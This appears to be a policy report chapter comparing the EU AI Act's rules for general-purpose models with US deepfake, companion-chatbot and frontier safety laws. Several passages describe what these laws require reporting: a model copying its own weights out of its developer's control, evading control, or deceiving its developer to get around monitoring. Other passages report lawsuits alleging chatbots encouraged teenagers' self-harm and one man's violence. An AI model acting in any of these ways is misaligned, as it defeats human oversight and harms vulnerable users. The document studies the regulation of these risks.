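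Nine days later the three governments argued in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the governments wanted no binding rules on these models in the Act and no sanctions at first. The Decoder quotes Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, telling Reuters that Europe needed to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

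The three governments called their plan "mandatory self-regulation". Its weakness was that the companies that use a model cannot find or fix many of its flaws. A hospital can test whether a chatbot gives sound advice to patients, but it cannot retrain the model or find out what else the model can do. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act that left out foundation models would be a "historic failure".

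Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, described the Council as divided days before the last round of talks and singled out Mistral as a loud critic of the compliance burden. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe asked negotiators to regulate high-risk applications of general-purpose models and not "the underlying technology as such". Like BusinessEurope a year earlier, they claimed to be defending the Act's original design, and they used its risk tiers as an argument against regulating models.

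### What changed in the last ten days

On 28 November, Spain sent the other governments a compromise that covered both models and systems. Negotiators reached a deal with Parliament between 6 and 8 December, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2024) describes the result.

| Point at issue | Spanish compromise, 28 November 2023 | Deal, 8 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the heavier duties apply | 10^26 floating-point operations | 10^25 floating-point operations |
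| Number of business users | 10,000 in the EU is enough to show wide reach | One of several criteria when the Commission designates a model |
| Who must evaluate models | Every general-purpose developer | Only developers of models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission updates the compute threshold | Implementing act, supervised by member states | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |

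The deal narrowed the duty to evaluate but applied the heavier duties at a tenth of the compute. The compute threshold is set by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed about a thirtieth of the threshold.

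Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The lower threshold therefore covered it, while the Council's original figure might have covered no model then on the market. Ten days before the deal, the main text under discussion could have exempted every existing model from the systemic-risk duties unless it had enough business users or regulators decided to include it.

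Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, still considers the threshold too high. He focuses on political harms such as disinformation, which small models can produce in quantity, so model size is a poor test for those harms. Compute is a better guide to the rare abilities behind catastrophic risk, though it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more from the same amount of training. The Commission therefore has a duty to adjust the threshold and can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

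### What developers of the largest models must do

Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Under Article 55, the developer's main duties are to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it against intruders.

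The recitals mention chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control and models that copy themselves, so Article 55 is a frontier rule even by a strict standard. But the legal definition of systemic risk also includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so the same assessment can cover both discrimination and engineered pathogens.

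The Act gives few details on how to carry out these duties, and a Code of Practice supplies the rest. The AI Office, a new unit inside the Commission, organised the drafting. Independent experts led the work, with close to a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups, and published the final text in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

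A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework stating how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each new model it must then examine at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The provider compares the results with the limits it set beforehand, adds safeguards where needed, and sends a report to the AI Office before releasing the model. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

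The Code also covers some near misses that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the developer's control. They have five days to do so, compared with two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Mistral's decision to sign is surprising after its 2023 campaign, and may mean that the duties were less burdensome than it had feared.

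But experience with the high-risk tier cannot explain why companies were ready to sign, because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. Several signatories had been writing their own safety frameworks since 2023, and many had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Their preparation came from this voluntary work on catastrophic risk, which counts against the version of the groundwork claim in which companies learn to meet frontier rules by first complying with harm-based ones.

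Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, makes the opposite complaint, that the AI Act mainly regulates models and the EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms, so neither properly covers chatbots. A 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack with ChatGPT, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate later found that eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan violence. Kaun describes the AI Act's duties on models as transparency duties, which overlooks Article 55. Her complaint still shows how much the Act had changed since the 2021 version, which dealt almost entirely with uses of AI.

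### The model rules are now in force and the high-risk rules are late

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission used the mildest of these powers that same month, when it sent requests for information. The AI Office has yet to show that it can win a dispute with a large developer over whether a model is safe enough.

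The high-risk duties, which the Commission had planned first, have been postponed. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the original Act set dates of August 2026 for systems on the list of uses and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law, the Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

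The case for delay rested on cost and uncertainty. In 2021 the Commission expected modest costs. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), on EU Monitor, put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, a total of between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. The estimate assumed that companies would know what compliance required. But the European standards bodies responsible for turning the Act's general wording into technical specifications had not finished as the deadline approached.

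Companies also objected to the paperwork. Schnitzer and colleagues had four specialists classify the 87 requirements for high-risk systems. Only a minority dealt directly with risks specific to AI, while most prescribed internal procedures or documents. Most of the team work for Siemens, which has an interest in lighter rules, but they published their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Having to document a procedure can make a system safer, for instance by forcing someone to notice that nobody has tested the system, so the count does not show that most of the requirements are useless.

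Such complaints fitted work the Commission had already begun. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* explains that the Commission was revising laws on matters from agriculture to sustainability to cut bureaucracy and remove contradictions. It proposed the AI changes in November 2025 as part of a digital package that it expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Kaun objected that a delay would lead companies to think compliance could wait, but she was more worried by proposed changes that would let providers judge the risk of their own systems.

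The rules for general-purpose models also met opposition. In spring 2025 the US government lobbied against the Code of Practice. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the general-purpose and high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose rules took effect on schedule in August.

In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had set off much of the European debate about competitiveness, asked for a pause only in the high-risk stage. He thought the Code had clarified what developers had to do. The Omnibus likewise postponed the high-risk duties but let the Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin on schedule. The Commission's proposal would also have strengthened the AI Office by putting it in charge of systems that a company builds on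 its own general-purpose model.

The most likely reason is that the model rules cost European businesses much less. The high-risk tier affects any company that supplies or uses AI in hiring, lending or machinery, while the systemic-risk duties apply to perhaps a dozen developers, most of them American or Chinese. If harm-based rules crowded out frontier rules by provoking a backlash over costs, that backlash should have weakened both. In Europe, it weakened the harm-based rules, but the frontier rules survived.

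Lawmakers also used the Omnibus to add a harm-based prohibition. From 2 December 2026 the Act will ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its addition through a law meant to lighten the burden on companies suggests that objections to cost carry little weight when a harm is vivid and the rule is narrow.

### Whether the tiers obstructed the model rules or carried them

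The best evidence for crowding-out is the argument that opponents of the model rules made between 2022 and 2023. BusinessEurope, CCIA Europe and the three governments could all say that the Act regulated uses, and that rules for models went against its principles. If a few votes in the Council had gone differently, that argument might have reduced the frontier rules to a code of conduct without penalties.

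But opponents did not need the tiers to make this objection. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, even though California had no equivalent of the AI Act. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have had a commercial reason to oppose duties on their models under any law, but the tiers made the objection easier to express and perhaps more respectable.

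The tiers probably did more lasting harm by giving the model rules the form of product-safety law, which begins when a product reaches the market. The Act therefore leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A law designed around catastrophic risk would more likely begin with training, because a model can be stolen, or can attack other computers during a test, before anyone sells it. The Code partly makes up for this by asking signatories to assess models during development.

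The argument that regulating present harms lays groundwork for governing catastrophic risks depends mainly on timing. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, and it usually consults for a year or more first. The AI Act then took 32 months to go from proposal to political agreement. When ChatGPT appeared, Parliament was already considering the bill, and negotiators who knew the subject reached a deal on general-purpose models a little over a year later. Britain had no such bill and still has no frontier AI statute, despite hosting the 2023 summit. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Britain's government also preferred voluntary commitments, and California later passed a separate frontier law without attaching it to an older bill.

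The model rules also reused parts of the older bill. The 2021 draft already gave authorities the power to withdraw or recall an AI system, and the Commission can now do the same to a frontier model. The deal set the same maximum fines for developers of general-purpose models as for providers of high-risk systems. The model rules also kept the bill's definition of a serious incident, with the faults already described. Negotiators had more to trade because the bill was broad. Governments accepted closer oversight of police use of AI, for example, in return for exemptions they wanted. No document shows a similar exchange over foundation models, but Parliament was in a stronger position than it would have been with a bill on models alone.

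The AI Office is weaker evidence than it may appear that regulating present harms lays the groundwork for governing catastrophic risks. In its briefing of 28 November 2023, the Council presidency explained that national authorities would keep supervising ordinary AI systems and that a central office would be necessary only if governments accepted the new rules for general-purpose models. The risk tiers alone would have produced a network of national product inspectors. Europe has a central body with power over frontier models because Parliament insisted on regulating them.

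Without the tiers, the Commission might have waited until 2023 to propose a law centred on frontier models. That law would probably have addressed catastrophic risk better. But if it had moved at the AI Act's pace, negotiations would have reached their final stage in 2026, when European governments were postponing AI rules to save money.

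## Deepfake and companion chatbot laws: from incident to statute

Some of the AI laws that passed most easily in the United States began with harm to particular teenagers. Fake nude images made by students led to a federal law in 2025, and the suicides of chatbot users led to statutes in more than a dozen states.

### From school deepfakes to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn ordinary photographs of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and several classmates into fake nudes, then shared them on Snapchat. Girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned of similar images of themselves that month. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reached tens of millions of people on X.

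Berry's family spent months trying to get the pictures off Snapchat and succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz stepped in. Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, but the House did not vote in time, so the senators reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, nineteen months after the Texas images appeared.

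The Act closely follows the family's complaint. It makes publication a crime and gives websites and apps that host users' posts 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, has enforced that duty since May 2026. But the Act places no duty on the company whose tool made the image, so a regulator enforcing it will learn how quickly websites answer complaints but very little about AI models.

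### From the families' lawsuits to chatbot statutes

A *companion chatbot* simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that one of these chatbots had drawn her son, Sewell Setzer III, into a romantic and sexual relationship before his death. New York passed the first companion chatbot law as part of its May 2025 budget. The law requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

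In California, state senator Steve Padilla had introduced a similar bill, SB 243, in January 2025. Adam Raine died that April after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. His parents sued in August. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) summarises their complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a session or alerted his family. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Adam's father, Matthew, and Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, twenty months after Setzer's death.

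NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots. Character.AI settled several of them in January 2026, including Garcia's. In another case, closer to catastrophic risk, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google responded that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Most of the new rules on what a chatbot may say protect only children, so they would not have applied to him.

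State legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 14 by 1 July (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Most resemble the California and New York laws of 2025. California went further on 10 September, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which the legislature named Adam's Law. New York followed on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour towards minors (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

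Congress has moved more slowly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar minors from AI companions, require operators to verify users' ages, and set fines of up to $250,000 for offering a chatbot that urges minors to harm themselves or engages them in sexual content. The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz and three other senators introduced in April 2026, relies on parents instead. Children under 13 would need an account that a parent manages, and teenagers would need a parent's consent. But the bill doesn't require companies to check ages, so a child who claims to be an adult would mostly escape its protections.

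The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, but by August the full Senate had not voted on it. Neither bill appears to have passed by the start of December. The two chambers also disagree about children's online safety more generally. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House approved its package by 267 votes to 117 after removing a duty of care that senators considered essential. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Grande (2026), in *How A Dem-Led Congress Could Shape AI, Kids' Privacy Rules*, expects them to press for online safety rules. They will have to reintroduce any bill not yet enacted when the new Congress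 meets in January 2027.

### Why these bills pass

Lawmakers considering these bills have met the people harmed. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the ceremony where Newsom signed Adam's Law and told the audience that the law would save lives.

Child safety also appeals to both parties. Of the states that passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, Democrats controlled six and Republicans eight. The parties differ mainly on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican bills tend to be stricter. The Trump administration, which has tried to stop states from regulating AI, said it would spare child-safety laws, and Brennen suspects that this promise steered legislatures towards the subject.

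Laws on companion chatbots demand little of most businesses that use AI. SB 243 exempts customer-service bots, such as a bank's, and requires the companies it covers to provide notices and a crisis procedure. Consumer advocates consider the law friendly to industry, according to NPR, whose reporting suggests that companies have helped keep its successors that way. A Republican legislator in Colorado said that a Google lobbyist had been looking for a sponsor for the chatbot bill there. Colorado's final law excludes twelve categories of chatbot. One critic told NPR that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude could claim an exemption, and that Gemini might qualify as part of a search engine. Sean Camacho, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it was aimed at chatbots that form intimate relationships with children and had to leave room for ordinary commercial uses.

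If the critic is right, Colorado's law exempts the main products of the companies that frontier rules target. In that case, legislators there will have shown that they can regulate chatbots, but they will have imposed nothing on the developers of the most capable models.

Low cost is only part of the explanation, though. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he objected that the bill could effectively ban the technology for young people, and promised another bill within a year that would build on SB 243. The result was SB 1119, which requires much more of companies. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed duties it considered burdensome and overly prescriptive. The state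 senate still passed it 39–0, and OpenAI endorsed it on the day of the signing. *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups similarly called New York's October law vague and too broad. As the groundwork claim predicts, California's modest first law gave legislators a base for a stronger one, although both laws deal with the same harm.

### Which systems count as companions

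California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like answers, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help. It also excludes simple voice-controlled speakers and video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex.

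The GUARD Act originally covered any chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapy. Under the Judiciary Committee's replacement definition, a chatbot must simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction and also meet one of two conditions. The first is that it repeatedly expresses affection for users or responds when they disclose their feelings. The second is that it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". The table applies both definitions to three kinds of system.

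| System | SB 243 | GUARD Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play app, such as Character.AI | Covered | Covered, because its characters have personas and express affection |
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | Probably covered, because it can keep someone company and people use it for more than work | Probably covered once a user confides in it |
| Agent with no persona that searches a network for security flaws | Not covered | Not covered |

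SB 243 probably covers general assistants, though no court has tested its definition of a companion chatbot. The GUARD Act would cover them too if Congress passed it. An assistant's maker could argue that it built a productivity tool, but SB 243 exempts such a tool only if people use it for nothing else, and Raine's case shows how easily a conversation about homework can move to other subjects.

An agent falls outside both definitions because it offers no relationship. If a developer sold an assistant and an agent based on the same model, the chatbot law would apply only to the assistant. Covering the agent would achieve little, because a requirement such as SB 243's reminder for children to take a break every three hours would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer. SB 243 also regulates only those who make a companion available to users in California, so it doesn't apply to a model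 that a company is still testing privately.

New York's October law uses a looser definition. According to The Indian Express, it covers generative AI systems that converse in ordinary language and give "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", with no mention of a relationship. Read literally, that could include many agents. But the law prohibits particular behaviour towards minors, such as pretending to be human, flattering them or urging them to keep secrets. An agent searching for security flaws would rarely need to do any of these.

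### Rules borrowed from social media

Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who studies online abuse of teenagers, argues in Tech Policy Press that legislators have applied their experience of social media to a different technology. Rules designed to protect children from strangers on social networks miss the source of the danger when a child is talking only to an AI assistant. Raine's conversations reportedly began with schoolwork and became more personal over months, while safeguards that worked early in a session failed later. Hinduja concludes that banning a category of product would not have dealt with this problem, which can develop in any assistant.

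Chatbot policy appears to be borrowing from social media regulation. Connecticut put its chatbot rules into a bill on social media addiction, and Denver's schools blocked ChatGPT partly because a new group-chat feature might lead to cyberbullying. New York's October law takes its system of age checks from an earlier statute on addictive feeds.

Hinduja's criticism of the GUARD Act is partly overstated. He writes that any assistant with a name would count as a companion because it presents a consistent character. But the amended text also requires the chatbot to present itself as a sentient being, a character or a social entity, so an assistant that calls itself a computer program may not qualify. His objection to the other half of the definition is stronger. A chatbot could become a regulated companion because a teenager mentions a bad day, and the company would then have to bar all minors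 from using it. He considers SB 243 a better model. Its definition is also very broad, but this matters less because the law requires a notice and a crisis procedure rather than a ban.

SB 1119 addresses some of his criticism. It contains typical social-media rules, such as limits on notifications and advertising and a default limit of two hours a day, but it also restricts a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. For users aged 16 and 17, it allows that memory by default only with controls against the gradual weakening of safeguards. These memory rules directly address the pattern in the Raine case and have no obvious equivalent in rules for social networks.

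The usual reply to such criticism is that protecting children needs no further justification. Hochul, quoted in WPDH's *NY First in the Nation with AI Law for Kids*, said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been prevented". A law that prevents some of them is worth having even if it is clumsy and does nothing about engineered viruses. Hinduja would keep most of the protections, including strict rules for products built to sustain a relationship, so his objection is to their scope.

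But the reply doesn't excuse a bill that fails to protect children. Nhando compared the GUARD and CHATBOT bills with the allegations in the lawsuits and found that neither would require a company to act while a child is in crisis. OpenAI could have received all 377 warnings and done nothing without violating either bill. SB 1119, by contrast, requires an operator that sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to notify a linked parent, where that is safe, or connect the child to a crisis line.

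### What could be reused against catastrophic risk

Of these laws, SB 1119 is closest in form to a frontier rule. From July 2027, the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators that admit children to assess a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. They must describe their methods, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and reduce the risks they find. Developers of the largest models do something similar under the EU's Code of Practice.

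Operators must assess a much narrower set of harms. These include physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination, but only where a child suffers the harm through using the chatbot. An operator could therefore complete the assessment without asking whether its model would help an adult make a weapon. Adding weapons to the list would be a small change to the text, but a company that excludes children would still be exempt from the assessment. Legislators would also have to change who must assess a model and when.

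Companies may learn less from the duty than it seems. OpenAI and its main competitors were testing their models for dangerous capabilities before any of these laws existed. A company that sells only role-play characters has more to learn from its first risk assessment, but it is unlikely to be training the models that frontier rules cover.

SB 243's reporting duty would be harder to adapt. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. The law limits the reports to these items, so the office would not hear about other kinds of failure, and a public health office would have little use for a report of a cyberattack. SB 1119 will give the public a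 way to complain to the state attorney general, but people can complain only after somebody has noticed a harm.

Audit requirements are more promising. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators will need an independent child-safety audit by 2029, or before their first public release if that is later, and then every two years. They must send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from this until 2032.

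Newsom had signed two general laws on auditing the day before. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with standards of independence. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405 and helped write SB 1119, said outside auditors were essential to keeping AI safe for communities and critical infrastructure. Child-safety audits could give a new profession regular paid work, which might make it easier for the state to find auditors for frontier models later, although auditors who can judge crisis procedures may know nothing about biological weapons.

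The lawsuits may be as useful as the statutes. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia bring product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could rule, so other judges need not follow the decision. If they do, someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could argue that a model was defectively designed. Public officials are also gaining experience. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on existing consumer protection laws, and their lawyers may be able to demand internal documents from a leading frontier developer.

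If the groundwork claim is right, lawmakers who pass a harm-based law should also go on to sponsor frontier bills. The same lawmakers often work on both, but several started with frontier risk. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced AI systems before release in September 2025, a month before they introduced the GUARD Act. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, found them still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation a year later. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act before helping with the October chatbot law. Chatbot laws therefore cannot have led these legislators to frontier risk, though they evidently did not distract them from it either.

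Support from both parties has not so far carried over to frontier safety laws. By July 2026, all the states that had enacted such a law, or were about to, had Democratic legislatures. Eight Republican-led states had passed chatbot laws that year, but none had followed with a law on frontier models.

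## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California and New York each enacted both a chatbot law and a frontier law in 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier safety, on 29 September and the companion-chatbot law SB 243 two weeks later. New York included its first chatbot law in its May budget, and in June its legislature passed a frontier bill, the RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists three other states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of the year: Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. None of them had a frontier law. (Utah considered one in 2026, HB 286, but it failed.)

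A legislature that passes laws on both present harms and frontier safety in one session evidently has time for both. But crowding-out would also weaken frontier rules, and both states ended up with much weaker rules than their lawmakers had first passed. To test whether crowding-out was the cause, we need to know who removed the stronger duties and why.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which covered models that took at least 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, hire an outside auditor, have a way to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed or injured people or damaged property, its developer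 could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

California legislators passed SB 1047 "overwhelmingly" in 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024), in the same session as more than a dozen AI bills on narrower subjects. The bill failed because the governor vetoed it, not for lack of legislative attention.

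Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that ignoring smaller models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

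Newsom's message rejecting SB 1047 contains the most direct evidence of crowding-out in either state. He contrasted the bill with "thoughtful proposals" on current risks such as deepfakes and privacy threats, and said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. Those bills let him reject SB 1047 without appearing to oppose AI regulation.

But he did not claim they were enough. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that a state law might be justified if Congress did not act.

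### From the experts' report to SB 53

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the group's final report in June 2025, after public comment on a draft.

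The working group called its approach "trust but verify". National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the group's main recommendations as evidence-based policymaking, transparency, reporting of adverse events, and thresholds that regulators can adapt. The group also favoured stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of models. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group wanted developers to disclose what they know about the dangers of their models, because they know more about them than anyone else.

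Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. He rewrote it in July 2025 to include the group's findings, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report "perhaps gave the green light" for this. The new bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its board, and its penalties based on training costs. It kept whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It also kept independent audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis.

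According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made before the final vote to address opponents' concerns removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including outside testers and auditors. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the harm threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

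The experts' report does not explain all of these cuts. The working group had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size, which the final bill relies on. The committee's account points to industry pressure.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

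SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires the model to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
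- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The "single incident" requirement excludes most present harms from the law. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, the deaths would exceed the definition's threshold but would not come from one incident. The gradual erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes would not count either.

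A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law sets no minimum standard for safety, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. The company can drop a commitment by changing the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

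The law also covers unreleased models that a company uses internally. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Chatbot laws have no equivalent, because they apply to products offered to users.

Every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or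 monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Many near misses therefore go unreported. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty to tell the state unless somebody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, covers serious breaches of this kind. SB 53 was broader before the September amendments, which limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm.

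Employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. These are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large". Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $500 million on computing for a model could have faced a penalty of $50 million for a first violation if that model caused serious harm.

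### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, before SB 53 reached its final form. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original text, published by the New York State Senate, also counted specified events as safety incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could have included near misses.

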